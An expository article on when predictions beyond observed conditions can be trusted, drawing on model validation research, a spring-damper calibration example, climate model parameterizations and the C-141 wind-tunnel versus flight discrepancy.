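# Extrapolation beyond observed regimes: how tested model components support predictions of future climate and new aircraft designs

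## Prediction outside the observed range, and what a model is made of

Extrapolation is prediction for conditions, or of a quantity, for which there are no observations. Governments and companies rely on it for some of their largest decisions. The right height for a sea wall built today depends on the climate of 2100, and an aircraft manufacturer has to commit to the shape of a new wing years before it first flies. In both cases the prediction comes from a model, usually a computer program that solves equations for moving air and water or for bending metal.

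The blended wing body, an aircraft whose fuselage and wings merge into one lifting surface, is a current example. The California company JetZero is developing a 250-passenger airliner of this type. Norris's *JetZero Takes The Wraps Off Blended Wing Body Development Plans* reports that an investment by United Airlines opens the way to a firm order for up to 100 of them, with options for another 100. The full-scale demonstrator is scheduled to fly in late 2027, according to AVweb's *JetZero Adds $100 Million To Push All-Wing Demonstrator Toward Flight*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Subscale Model of Blended-Wing Body Jet* describes the model that has flown so far, which has a 23-foot wingspan and is about one-eighth the size of the planned aircraft. JetZero expects a 30–50% gain in fuel efficiency, but a Hamburg University study disputes the figure, as Travel Extra's *JAL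 partners with JetZero on blended wing aircraft* notes. No full-size aircraft has flown yet, so measurements can't settle the dispute.

Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) compares two ways of forecasting the daily high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Ninety percent of the actual highs fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service forecast, compared with 14°F when the forecast was simply the previous day's high. Anyone can rely on those margins without knowing how the forecasting model works. Climate projections have no such record. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026), who propose a set of standard tests for climate models in *ClimateBench v2.0*, stress that projections concern conditions outside the instrumental record, with few chances to check them in time to be useful.

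### Why a good fit does not settle the matter

Take two formulas:

y = x

y = x + 0.01x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 one of the factors in the added term is zero, so the formulas agree exactly. Between those points they differ by at most 0.01, which is too small to measure reliably with an instrument that reads to the nearest 0.05. At x = 4 they give 4 and 4.24, and at x = 10 they give 10 and 60.4.

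A person with data from 0 to 3 could collect a thousand more points in that range with the same instrument and still learn little about x = 10. Choosing y = x because it is simpler means making an assumption about the world that doesn't come from the data. Many real springs, for example, follow a straight line for small stretches but stiffen for large ones.

Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) state in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* that agreement between a model and observations ensures only that the model can predict the observed quantities under the observed conditions, and "implies nothing" about anything else.

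Error bars also become unreliable outside the range of the training data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares several statistical methods that attach a margin of error to each prediction. Within the training range, every method's margins contained the true value about as often as they should. When the comparison included points outside that range, none of the methods' margins did. Modeling assumptions determine most of the prediction there, and the data constrain it only weakly. Any reason to trust one formula over another must therefore come from something other than how well it fits the data.

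### A new case can be familiar to the parts

Suppose an engineer has stretched a 1 m steel rod by up to 1 mm and recorded the force at each step. A colleague now needs the force that will stretch a 30 m rod of the same steel and thickness by 15 mm. That extension is fifteen times the largest one tested, but each short piece of steel responds to its own strain, which is the extension divided by the length. The tests covered strains up to 0.1%, and the long rod will reach only 0.05%. The engineer has therefore already measured the force the colleague needs, which is the force that stretched the short rod by 0.5 mm.

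The same reasoning can also reveal a danger. If a 10 cm rod is stretched by 0.5 mm, the extension is well inside the tested range, but the strain is 0.5%, five times the tested maximum. Most steels begin to deform permanently before they reach that strain.

Strain here is a local variable, meaning a quantity that a component responds to directly, not a description of the whole system. A component is a part of a model that represents one process or material property, such as drag, cloud formation or, in the rod, stiffness. Its validity limits are the range of its own inputs over which people have tested it or know that its approximations hold. Components usually have more than one input. The rod's stiffness also depends on temperature, so a test at room temperature is weak evidence of its stiffness in a furnace, whatever the strain. William Oberkampf, a specialist in testing simulations, describes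 the tested range in NAFEMS's *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023) as a region in a space of many dimensions, including material properties, geometry and loads. Accuracy varies even inside that region, because a model's approximations are better in some conditions than in others.

The step from the short rod to the long one also relies on two well-established facts. A rod at rest carries the same force along its whole length (neglecting its weight), and the extensions of its pieces add up. Oliver and colleagues call a model composite when it combines well-established theory like this with less certain components. They observe that each embedded component has its own range of conditions, separate from that of the whole system. The whole system can therefore operate under new conditions while every component stays within its tested range. They set formal conditions for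 this reasoning and apply them to a spring and a damper.

Falling balls are a less tidy example. The National Research Council imagines timed drops of a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights up to 60 m, and asks how long a softball would take to fall 100 m. Both the ball and the height are new. Gravity is the established theory and air drag is the uncertain component. Drag depends on speed, and by the standard drag formula a softball reaches a little under 30 m/s in a 100 m fall, a speed that a bowling ball passes within 60 m. The softball therefore stays within the tested speeds even though the height is new, much as with the rod. However, drag also depends on how smooth the surface is, and the Council's model describes each ball only by its radius and density. A softball's radius and density lie between those of the tested balls, but its fall time could still differ from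 the prediction because of its surface. Choosing the right local variable takes knowledge of the process, since leaving out an input can invalidate the argument.

The Council also tries a cruder method, which leaves drag out of the equation of motion and instead adds to each computed drop time a correction proportional to the height, adjusted to match the measured drops. This works well for the tested balls. But the correction is not derived from the physics of air, and the Council considers its results suspect for greater heights, where the balls move faster.

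When a model predicts beyond its data, the distance from the data matters less than whether the system starts to behave differently. A regime is a range of conditions within which a system behaves in broadly the same way. Smooth and turbulent flow are different regimes, as are steel that springs back and steel that stays bent. *Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that errors generally grow as a prediction moves away from the sampled conditions, and that credibility also depends on staying in a regime where the system's main patterns of motion persist.

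Calibration means setting a model's adjustable numbers so that its output matches data. Validation means testing whether a model is accurate enough for a stated purpose by comparing it with observations. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Scientists use measured surface speeds to calibrate the unknown friction between ice and ground. They validate the model against the last decade's movement of the grounding line, where the ice loses contact with the ground and begins to float. Then they use it to forecast the glacier's mass in 2100, which is a different quantity under different conditions. Calling such a model "validated" would mean little by itself. The National Research Council wants any such statement to name the quantity, the accuracy and the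 conditions to which it applies.

If a model includes a flexible correction term, calibration can leave a wrong number in the model undetected, because the correction can make up for the error wherever there are data. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) describes this problem and a method designed to avoid it. Given data from low and medium temperatures, the method accurately predicted held-out measurements at high temperatures. The paper attributes this success to recovering the physically correct number, since the model could have closely matched the data without it.

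### Inside a climate model and a wing model

A climate model is a very large composite model, in some cases with more than a million lines of code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* explains that its core is a set of equations for the conservation of momentum, mass and energy in a moving fluid. The model solves these equations at points on a three-dimensional grid. For the atmosphere, the points typically lie about 100 km apart in some 50 layers, and the model advances in time steps of 10 to 30 minutes.

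Clouds and the rising currents that produce rain are much smaller than 100 km. Modelers represent such processes with a parameterization, a simplified formula for something too small or too complex to calculate directly. It takes its inputs from the grid. For example, it might estimate how much of a grid box is cloudy from the average humidity in the box. Most parameterizations are based partly on theory and partly on fits to observations, and modelers tune some of the numbers in them until the whole model reproduces the climate of recent decades.

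Like other components, parameterizations have validity limits, and some of these depend on the model's grid size as well as the weather. Modelers devised many parameterizations for grids of 100 to 1,000 km, assuming that the processes inside a grid box are much smaller than the box. Watson-Parris and colleagues point out that this assumption becomes inadequate on grids of about 10 km, where the model already calculates part of the convection directly. They also warn that as models grow more complex, the semi-empirical formulas in them are increasingly at risk of fitting the present climate too closely.

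The climate model output that gets the most attention is climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global mean surface temperature after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat that escapes to space, and the surface warms until outgoing energy balances incoming energy again. How far it must warm depends on feedbacks, such as whether clouds come to reflect more sunlight or less. In a physics-based model, the sensitivity results from the components acting together rather than being entered by the modeler. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) recounts that this range combines evidence from individual feedbacks, the historical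 energy budget and ancient climates.

A wing model is built in a similar way. Flow equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in the air. Turbulent eddies are too small and numerous to calculate individually around a whole aircraft, so engineers usually compute the average flow and add a turbulence model, a component that estimates the eddies' effect on that average. A structural model then turns the air pressure into bending and internal stress, with stiffness and strength taken from material tests. Simple beam theory, a common choice for slender structures, is valid only when deflections are small. If the wing is flexible, its bending changes the flow, which changes the bending again, so engineers have to solve the two models together.

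### The claim

The rod example suggests two claims about when an extrapolation deserves trust. The first is that component checks help to justify it, and the second is that nothing else can.

The argument for component checks is nearly deductive. If a model contains every element of the real system, each element is correct, and the modelers have coupled them correctly, then its predictions must be accurate. The National Research Council calls this the "logical" approach, in contrast to a "predictive" approach that compares output with the real process. The argument is weakest in assuming that the model contains every element. A process can be too weak to notice under the tested conditions but become important under new ones, and checking the existing components won't reveal that it is missing. This is why the claim is only that component checks *help*. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes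 a deeper objection to the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who argue that modelers adjust the components of a climate model to suit one another, so nobody can judge them one at a time.

The bolder half of the claim is that nothing else can justify extrapolation. The Council comes close to this view, holding that there is "no alternative" to the logical approach where no data on the real process exist. But climate scientists often work with some data, even if it is incomplete. They test models against past climates, including the ice age of 21,000 years ago. They also look for results on which different models agree, though this agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems because models from different centers sometimes share code.

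The strongest counterexample so far is the warming since 2014. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, on balance cool it. As in the two-formula problem, a sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling can show the same warming up to 2014 as a less sensitive climate with weak cooling, then diverge from it later. Watson-Parris and colleagues tested how much ten more years of data would help. They took a simple climate model with uncertain sensitivity and aerosol cooling, and fitted it to temperatures from a full-scale model that stood in for the real Earth. With data up to 2014, the estimates of warming by 2050 spanned almost 1 K. Adding 2015–2025 cut the variance roughly in half, which narrows the typical spread by about 30%, and moved the estimate closer to the correct value.

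That result came from a single number for the whole system, the amount of warming since 2014, and no one inspected a component to get it. But the simple model already assumed that temperature follows from the planet's energy balance, so the new data only had to choose between values of two quantities. Without that physical structure, the data would only have added ten points to a curve. The test was also easy because it used only global averages and treated one model as the truth. Watson-Parris and colleagues themselves use the observed warming only to rule out climate models, because one number cannot reliably rank the models that remain.

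Refuting each half of the claim would take different evidence. If one aircraft broke up although all its components had passed their tests, that would not show that the tests were useless. But a single extrapolation that people had good reason to trust, with no support from knowledge of the parts, would refute the claim that only such knowledge can justify extrapolation. It would be hard to tell such a case from a lucky guess.

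## A spring and a damper: the conditions for a justified extrapolation

Engineers can easily predict the force on a long steel rod from tests on a short one when their formula for stiffness is accurate. But they often have to use a model component they know is somewhat wrong, and then it is less clear what they can predict. Oliver and colleagues set out conditions under which such a prediction is still justified. They try out the conditions on a mass attached to a spring and a damper, a device that resists motion the way a car's shock absorber does. The system exists only as equations they wrote themselves, so they could compare the prediction with the right answer.

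### The framework in symbols

The reliable theory takes the form

R(u, τ; r) = 0

and the component takes the form

τ ≈ τₘ(u; s, θ)

Newton's second law, for example, gives the acceleration that a force produces, but not the force that a particular spring exerts. That force is τ, which must come from outside the theory, and τₘ is a formula that estimates it.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the spring example |
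|---|---|---|
| R | the reliable theory | Newton's second law |
| r | the scenario: everything that specifies the case | the mass and its starting position |
| u | the state: the solution of the equations | the motion of the mass over time |
| τ | what the theory needs but does not supply | the forces of the spring and the damper |
| τₘ | the component that estimates τ | −kx for the spring, −cv for the damper |
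| θ | the component's adjustable numbers | the stiffness k and the damping coefficient c |
| s | the component's own conditions | the stretch of the spring; the speed and temperature of the damper |
| y | the observed quantities | positions of masses 1 and 2 at known times |
| q | the quantity to predict | the top speed of mass 5 |

The method relies on the difference between r and s, which both describe conditions. The length of the steel rod, for example, belongs to r, and the strain in the steel belongs to s. In an earlier report on the method, *Validating the Prediction of Unobserved Quantities*, Moser, Terejanu and colleagues (2012) point out that modelers can often extrapolate in r while interpolating in s, so that s stays between conditions they have already tested.

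The first condition for a justified extrapolation is that the less certain components stay within their tested ranges, so that modelers extrapolate only the reliable theory. The second is that the modelers represent each component's error in a form that carries over from the observed quantities to the predicted one.

### Where to put the error

The most common way to represent a model's error comes from the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, who in 2001 proposed adding a correction to the model's output:

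y = Y(u, τₘ; r) + δ(r)

Here Y is the calculation that turns the model's solution into an observable quantity. The correction δ is a flexible function fitted to the data together with the parameters θ. For instance, if a model's surface temperatures are 2 degrees too low at high power, the fitted δ will add 2 degrees there. The National Research Council finds that such a correction can improve predictions between data points and reduce the temptation to hide a model's flaws by over-tuning its parameters.

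However, the correction applies only to the observed quantity. An engineer who knows that a model's surface temperatures are 2 degrees too low still does not know the error in its estimate of the stress deep inside the machine. The engineer could add a second correction for the stress, but would have no data to set or test it. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (Portone, White and Hart, 2025) raises the same objection and adds that, even for an observed quantity, a purely statistical correction has limited accuracy outside the range of the data.

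Oliver and colleagues instead put an error term, εₘ, inside the component:

R(u, τₘ + εₘ; r) = 0

Uncertainty in the damper force makes the computed motion uncertain, along with every quantity that depends on the motion. Measured positions can narrow the range of possible errors in the force, and Newton's law converts the remaining uncertainty into a margin of error for the speed, even at a different mass.

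The National Research Council cautions, however, that embedded error terms are "not a panacea", because they can compensate for a bad choice of θ just as an output correction can. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) addresses this problem with a mathematical constraint that helps separate the error term's contribution from the model's.

A correction to the output can sometimes be useful for extrapolation. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* compares several methods on mirrors from chip-making machines. The mirrors reflect less light after heating, and each method used measurements at temperatures up to 400 degrees to predict reflectance between 400 and 500 degrees. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method had a typical error of 0.030, on a scale where the model's maximum reflectance is 0.68. Its 90% margins contained 97.5% of the new measurements,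 so it was imprecise but not misleading. The paper's own method, which also corrects the output, cut the error to 0.011. A third method, Bayesian projected calibration, gave a confident estimate of the mirror's physical properties, but its margins missed every high-temperature measurement. The observed and predicted quantities were the same in this test, so none of the methods had to take the harder step of predicting an unobserved quantity.

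### The same spring under three states of knowledge

The mass starts at rest at position 4, and the model of its motion is

mass × acceleration = −kx − cv

where x is its position and v its velocity. The model treats the damping coefficient c as constant. In the true system the damper turns motion into heat, its fluid warms up, and c falls. The coefficient is 1 when the fluid is at the temperature of its surroundings, which is 20, and about 0.72 when the fluid reaches 30 (the example has no units). The modeler does not know these equations. The available data are positions at one-second intervals up to 8 seconds, for a mass of 1 and a mass of 2, with random measurement errors of about 0.01. The task is to predict the top speed of a mass of 5.

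Suppose first that the modeler believes the model is perfect except that k and c are unknown. Fitting it to the mass-1 data gives a k of about 2.95, close to the true value of 3, and a c of about 0.8. The computed curve is so close to the data that the differences are hard to see on a graph. Oliver and colleagues then calculate a credibility for each data point, which is roughly the probability, according to the model, of a measurement at least as unlikely as the actual one. They would reject a model when this falls below a threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01. At 2, 6 and 8 seconds the credibility is about one in a million or less. The differences are small, but much larger than measurement error and the uncertainty in k and c can explain, so they conclude that the model is invalid for extrapolation.

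The rejected model would have predicted the top speed well. With the fitted values, it gives a top speed of about 2.6 for mass 5, within 2% of the speed found by solving the true equations with the fluid starting at the temperature of its surroundings. Damping has only a modest effect on the first swing. Without it, the top speed would be about 3.1, and a 10% error in c changes the top speed by less than 2%. But the modeler could not have known how large the error would be. The fit also left almost no uncertainty about k and c, so the margin of error around the prediction would probably have been too narrow to include the true speed.

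In the second state of knowledge, the modeler trusts the spring formula but suspects that the damping formula is wrong, without knowing how. Oliver and colleagues replace the single value of c with a spread of values and estimate the spread's center and width from the data. In ordinary calibration, the uncertainty about c shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, but this spread keeps some width however much data there is, because the width represents how much the damping has to vary to account for the measurements.

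Even so, the paper rejects extrapolation however the fit turns out, because a modeler who doesn't know what makes the damping vary can't say whether it will vary more or less at mass 5.

The third state of knowledge has the same equations, data and fit, and adds only the observation that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass on the same spring moves more slowly, so the damper produces heat more slowly, while the fluid keeps losing heat to its surroundings. The temperature should therefore vary less, and so should the damping. If this is right, the spread that fits mass 1 is wider than necessary for mass 5, so the margin of error will be conservative.

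Oliver and colleagues test this reasoning before relying on it. The credibility of the mass-1 points never falls below about 0.4, and the model also agrees well with the mass-2 points, which they had not used in the fit. They then recalibrate the model using only the mass-2 data, and the best-fitting standard deviation of c drops from about 0.041 to 0.023, as the heating explanation predicts. Finally, they predict the top speed for mass 5, and the true value lies well within the predicted range.

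The mathematician Ivo Babuška and colleagues had earlier compared separate calibrations for structures whose stiffness varied from place to place in an unknown way. They calibrated the same model separately to each experiment and checked whether the resulting predictions differed by enough to matter. This requires a model flexible enough to fit each experiment, and the constant-damping model cannot fit even the mass-1 data to within measurement error. Agreement between calibrations can also be misleading if they all share the same mistake.

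The second and third states differ only in the explanation. In the second state, the modeler could have run the same calculation and obtained the same correct answer, but the paper's point is that the modeler would have had no good reason to believe it. The contrast therefore concerns whether an extrapolation is justified, and doesn't show that extrapolating without an explanation leads to errors.

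The check on the explanation is also fairly weak because it compares only two masses, and causes other than heating could produce the same result. If the damping depended directly on speed, it would also vary less for a heavier, slower mass. This ambiguity does not affect the prediction here, which only requires the variation to shrink. If two explanations implied opposite changes under the new conditions, the modeler would need a test to distinguish them.

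The new mass is two and a half times the largest one tested, but it moves the damper at speeds that the lighter masses have already covered. With the fitted values, the top speed is about 5.0 for mass 1, 3.8 for mass 2 and 2.6 for mass 5. The extrapolation is therefore milder than the increase in mass alone would suggest, because r leaves the tested range while s stays inside it. This is a single constructed example, and a favorable one.

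### Error terms in harder problems

The damper's error shrinks as the mass increases, so a margin based on the existing data is wide enough. In many other problems the error grows. Portone and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a straight line to 100 simulated measurements of a slightly curved one. The fitted margins are too narrow to contain even the existing data. Beyond the data, the curve bends further away from the straight line, but the margins don't reflect the extra uncertainty.

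*Beyond Constant Error* (2026) deals with the same problem in nuclear physics, where theorists predict the properties of unmeasured atomic nuclei. An error term of constant size gave margins that were too wide for the nuclei in the training data and too narrow for those far from them. When the error term could grow with distance from the known nuclei, or with similar indicators, the margins contained the test values. Those values came from another nuclear model, not measurements, so the test shows that the method can work but not how fast the real error grows.

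More data alone won't make up for a model that has the wrong form. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) explains that standard Bayesian calibration keeps narrowing the spread of parameter values as data accumulate, even when the form is wrong. The paper tries an alternative that chooses the spread by how well it predicts the data. If the model is wrong, this spread doesn't collapse to a single value.

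Portone and colleagues also tested an embedded error term on a problem closer to real engineering, the spread of a contaminant through uneven ground. The uncertain component is a formula for dispersion, the extra spreading caused by water flowing faster in some places than in others. The simulated data came from a single well at position 1.4, up to time 0.2. The task was to predict the concentration at position 4 and time 1.5, far outside the data in both place and time.

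Calibration moved the most likely prediction toward the true value and cut the variance by about 70%, but the estimate of where the contaminant had started was wrong and overconfident. In preliminary work, a simpler error term had not been flexible enough. The one used instead sometimes produced negative concentrations, which are impossible, though calibration reduced the share of such results from 7% to 2%. According to the paper, no general method for constructing these terms exists, and one may not be feasible because the right form depends on the problem.

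Researchers have nevertheless used embedded error terms in combustion chemistry, groundwater flow and the parameterizations in climate models, according to the review *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025). Jakeman and colleagues see progress in estimating extrapolation error for composite models, but they think reliable methods for machine-learning models built entirely from data still need significant research.

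### Checks after the fit

A model that agrees with all the data has only avoided rejection so far. A noisy experiment makes this easier, and so does a wide error term, which can make almost any measurement plausible. Romero, in *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions*, proposes that modelers carry the uncertainty of the validation experiment into every later prediction, so passing a weak test leaves them with a wide margin of error.

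Oliver and colleagues add a stage that they call predictive assessment. The first step is to check whether the prediction depends on something the data didn't test, such as a number that none of the measurements constrain. This dependence is acceptable if the number is the speed of light, but not if it is the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction. In the spring example, the top speed depends strongly on the stiffness k, but the measured positions do too, so they constrain k well.

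A missing input is harder to notice. Suppose engineers test a damper on a bench at speeds too low to warm it, so they can't discover that temperature matters. The damper does warm up once it is installed in a machine, but there the engineers measure only where the mass comes to rest, which depends on the spring and not on the damper. Both the damper and the machine pass their tests, yet neither test shows how a hot damper behaves. A useful whole-system test has to measure something that the component affects, under conditions close enough to those of the prediction.

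Portone and colleagues' method quantifies this by estimating how much of the uncertainty in a prediction comes from each assumption in the model. In the contaminant problem, after they had calibrated the model, almost all of the uncertainty came from the dispersion formula, so better measurements of the other inputs would have helped little. For future work, they suggest applying the same analysis to validation tests. If dispersion strongly affects the prediction but hardly affects the measurements in a test, passing the test is weak support for the prediction. The method often needs at least 100,000 runs of the model, which is a serious obstacle when each run takes a lot of computation.

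The next check is whether any component operates outside its limits. Oliver and colleagues describe this as simple once the limits are known. Researchers run the model for the new conditions and look at the strains, temperatures or other local variables it produces. For some components, though, researchers don't yet know which variables define the limits. The check also uses the model's own output, so an error elsewhere in the model could make a component wrongly appear to be within its limits.

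Lastly, the prediction has to be precise enough for the decision at hand. If an engineer needs to know whether the top speed exceeds 2.5, a justified range of 2 to 3 is of little use.

### From single components to whole systems

Each kind of experiment supports a different part of this argument. Oliver and colleagues arrange them in a validation pyramid, an idea from earlier work by Babuška and colleagues. The base consists of many cheap, well-controlled experiments that each involve one component or very few. For example, a viscometer measures a fluid's resistance to flow in a simple rotating motion, and engineers can use the result in a complicated three-dimensional flow. Higher up, the experiments combine more components, cost more and are harder to control and measure. The top consists of tests of systems similar or identical to the one of interest.

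Calibration works best near the base, where the modeler can tell which component is responsible for a mismatch. In a whole-system test, a wrong value in one component can cancel an error in another. Tests near the top are more useful for validation because they can show whether the components still work when combined.

King, Arsenlis and colleagues, in *Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance using Experimental Data*, describe a hierarchy of this kind for a hypersonic cruise missile. It starts with single processes, such as air flowing over simple shapes and heat passing through a material. These combine in the burning away of the protective coating and the heating of the metal underneath, then in the complete thermal protection system, and finally in the whole missile. They expect that small extrapolations can rely on such a hierarchy, but warn that in large ones new physics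 or unexpected interactions could appear at the higher levels.

The main concern is the aging of materials in nuclear reactors, some of which operators hope to run for 80 years. Experiments with neutrons can take up to seven years, so researchers also bombard samples with ion beams, which cause damage a hundred to a thousand times faster. But neutrons in a reactor also turn some atoms into other elements, which changes the material's chemistry as the damage builds up. A model could match every ion-beam sample and still lack these processes, although in this case researchers know about them and can try to include them.

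Romero points out that even when modelers have validated every part separately, adding up the parts' uncertainties can miss some of the uncertainty in the whole if the parts interact in random ways. Modelers can find out whether this matters only by testing the assembled system.

Oliver and colleagues concede that their procedure might not detect a process that nobody has recognized, which is its most serious gap. In their example, the modeler knows from the start that only the spring and damper forces are important. Suppose instead that the mass slides along a rail, and that any mass above 3 bends the rail enough to rub against it. The data for masses 1 and 2 would show no sign of this. The spring and the damper would both stay within their tested ranges, and a sensitivity analysis could not examine a force that isn't in the model. The prediction would therefore pass every check even though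 the predicted speed was too high.

A test with a mass of 4 would expose the problem, which is why the authors consider experiments on the system of interest particularly valuable. When no such test is possible in time, modelers must judge from their knowledge of the physics whether the list of processes is complete.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes and colleagues have argued that nobody can validate a numerical model of a natural system, because agreement with observations never proves that a model is true. Moser and colleagues accept this argument but aim only to judge whether a model is accurate enough for its intended use. They add that even this will generally be impossible to establish beyond doubt.

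## Air flow over a new wing: from wind tunnel to flight

Engineers test small models of new wings in wind tunnels long before building the aircraft. A model can represent a wing thirty times its size because size, speed and air density affect the flow only in combination, through ratios without units called dimensionless numbers. If two wings have the same shape, meet the air at the same angle and have the same dimensionless numbers, the air flows over both in the same pattern. Engineers call this principle similarity.

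For an airliner wing, the numbers that matter most are the Mach number and the Reynolds number. The Mach number is the speed of the air divided by the speed of sound, and it determines how strongly the air compresses. The Reynolds number is

Re = ρVL/μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, μ its viscosity (internal friction) and L a length, usually the wing's chord, which is the distance from its front edge to its rear edge. The formula is the ratio of two forces per unit volume of air. Changing the air's speed by about V over a distance L takes a force of about ρV²/L, while friction between neighboring layers of air exerts about μV/L². If engineers write the equations of motion with distances in chords and speeds as multiples of V, the size of the wing appears only in the Reynolds number.

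Kilgore, Adcock and Ray tested the principle directly in *Simulation of Flight Test Conditions in the Langley Pilot Transonic Cryogenic Tunnel*. They ran the same airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, twice at Mach 0.85 and a Reynolds number of 8.6 million, once in warm gas at 4.9 atmospheres and once in gas at about −157°C and 1.2 atmospheres. The pressures along the airfoil were identical in the two runs.

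But ordinary tunnels can rarely match both numbers for a large aircraft. The table compares a wing with a 6 m chord, cruising at 11 km altitude, to a 0.2 m model at the same speed in sea-level air.

| | Full-size wing at 11 km | Model in sea-level air |
|---|---|---|
| Density (kg/m³) | 0.364 | 1.225 |
| Speed (m/s) | 250 | 250 |
| Chord (m) | 6 | 0.2 |
| Viscosity (kg/m·s) | 0.0000142 | 0.0000179 |
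| Mach number | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Reynolds number | about 38 million | about 3.4 million |

Testing the model at 288 m/s would match the Mach number, but the Reynolds number would still be just under 4 million. Matching the Reynolds number through speed alone would take about 2,800 m/s, eight times the speed of sound, and the flow would be very different from that over an airliner.

Like the length of the steel rod, the wing's size doesn't matter by itself. If a test matches the Reynolds and Mach numbers of flight, engineers don't have to extrapolate in either number, even if the aircraft doesn't exist yet. If the test is run at a Reynolds number of 4 million, they must extrapolate that number by a factor of about ten.

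### The shock wave on the C-141

That extrapolation went wrong in the 1960s with the Lockheed C-141, a jet transport built for the US Air Force.

Air speeds up as it passes over the top of a wing, so at Mach 0.85 some of it moves faster than sound. This supersonic region ends in a shock wave, a thin front where the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps. The boundary layer is the air next to the surface, which is slowed by friction with the wing. On a large wing it is at most a few centimeters thick. If the pressure rises too steeply along the wing, the slow air in this layer stops and reverses, and the flow separates from the surface.

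*Wind-Tunnel-Flight Correlation of Shock-Induced Separated Flow* (Loving, 1966) compared wing pressures measured in a wind tunnel and in flight for a cargo transport that later reports identify as the C-141. At Mach 0.75, with no supersonic flow over the wing, the two pressure curves had much the same shape. At Mach 0.85, somewhat faster than the aircraft cruised, they were very different, and the shock was about 20% of the chord farther back in flight than in the tunnel. The lift coefficient (lift divided by wing area and by ½ρV²) was 0.34 in flight and 0.24 in the tunnel. The lift also acted farther back in flight, so it pushed the nose down more strongly than the tunnel tests had predicted.

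Such errors can affect safety as well as efficiency. *Correlation of Data Related to Shock-Induced Trailing-Edge Separation* (Cahill and Connor, 1979) notes that the errors tend to be largest at high speed and high lift, where the air loads determine how strong the wing has to be. *Separation in transonic flow* (Elsenaar, 1997) repeats, as hearsay, a story that the C-141 needed extra weight in its tail for balance. Loving's report mentions no such weight and only cautions experimenters about using tunnel results when the flow has separated.

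Loving first considered whether the real wing had bent more than the model. Tunnel tests with several amounts of twist indicated that flexibility explained little of the difference, so the boundary layer seemed a more likely cause. The flow in a boundary layer can be laminar (smooth) or turbulent (mixed by eddies). On a full-size wing it becomes turbulent near the front edge. On a small model it would stay laminar much farther back, so engineers usually glued a thin strip of grit near the front edge to trigger turbulence.

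The strip gave the model the right kind of boundary layer but the wrong thickness. Measured as a fraction of the chord, the thickness of a turbulent layer varies roughly as

Re^(−1/5)

At a tenth of the flight Reynolds number, the boundary layer is about 1.6 times as thick, relative to the wing, as it is in flight. A thicker layer separates more easily when it meets the shock. The separated air then pushes the outer flow away from the surface, and the shock moves forward.

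Cahill and Connor describe a test that supports this explanation. Engineers fitted small vanes to a C-141 model at 70% of the chord, behind the shock, to stir faster air into the boundary layer. The separation near the rear edge disappeared. The shock also moved, even though nothing ahead of it had changed, because it had to be where its pressure jump was consistent with the pressure farther back.

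Elsenaar recounts an early warning from around 1950, when Helen Gamble and Barry Haines were testing an airfoil at Farnborough in England. They added a band of roughness at 8% of the chord to make the boundary layer turbulent, and the flow separated over the rear and the airfoil lost much of its lift. This astonished them, because engineers knew that turbulent layers generally resist separation better than laminar ones, and believed that triggering turbulence was the way to get a high-Reynolds-number result. Both ideas held for the flows people had studied, but a shock affects turbulent and laminar layers differently.

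### Imitating a larger wing

Loving's remedy was to move the grit strip back, so that the turbulent layer started later and had less distance in which to thicken. As the strip moved from 7.5% to 50% of the chord, the shock moved back too. With the strip removed, the layer became turbulent at about the middle of the chord on average, and the shock was practically where it had been in flight. Loving then calculated that the relative thickness of the layer at the rear edge was the same for the model as for the aircraft.

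Strip position also greatly affected the forces. At a slightly higher angle, the model without a strip had a lift-to-drag ratio about 20% higher than the model with the strip in its usual forward position. An engineer who tested only the usual position would have missed this, which is why Loving recommended testing several positions to see how sensitive a design was to strip position.

This was still only one wing, and the flight result was already known. Blackwell's *Preliminary Study of Effects of Reynolds Number and Boundary-Layer Transition Location* (1969) made a cleaner comparison by testing one airfoil in one tunnel at Reynolds numbers of 3 million and 16.8 million. The airfoil had the same cross-section as the wing of the T-33 jet trainer, and the results at the higher Reynolds number agreed well with pressures measured on the T-33 in flight. At 3 million, with the strip near the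 front edge, the shock was too far forward and too much of the flow separated. Moving the strip back to 40–45% of the chord brought the shock position, the rear-edge pressure and the boundary layer into good agreement with the results at 16.8 million.

The best position varied somewhat with speed and angle, however, so engineers needed a way to calculate it before they had flight data. Blackwell used boundary-layer theory to find the position that would give the model the same boundary-layer shape at the rear edge as the full-size wing, and this predicted the best positions with acceptable accuracy. The technique is an application of similarity. Although the model has the wrong overall Reynolds number, local conditions are roughly right in the region that controls the separation.

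Cahill and Connor explain why engineers could not instead have predicted the shock position in flight by measuring it at several low Reynolds numbers and extending the curve. In 1975, Lockheed tested a half-model of the C-141 at Reynolds numbers between those of the earlier tunnel tests and those of flight. After allowing for differences in the local angle of the wing, the engineers traced the whole discrepancy to the Reynolds number. But the curves varied greatly in shape between conditions, and no simple extension of the low-Reynolds-number part gave the right value in flight.

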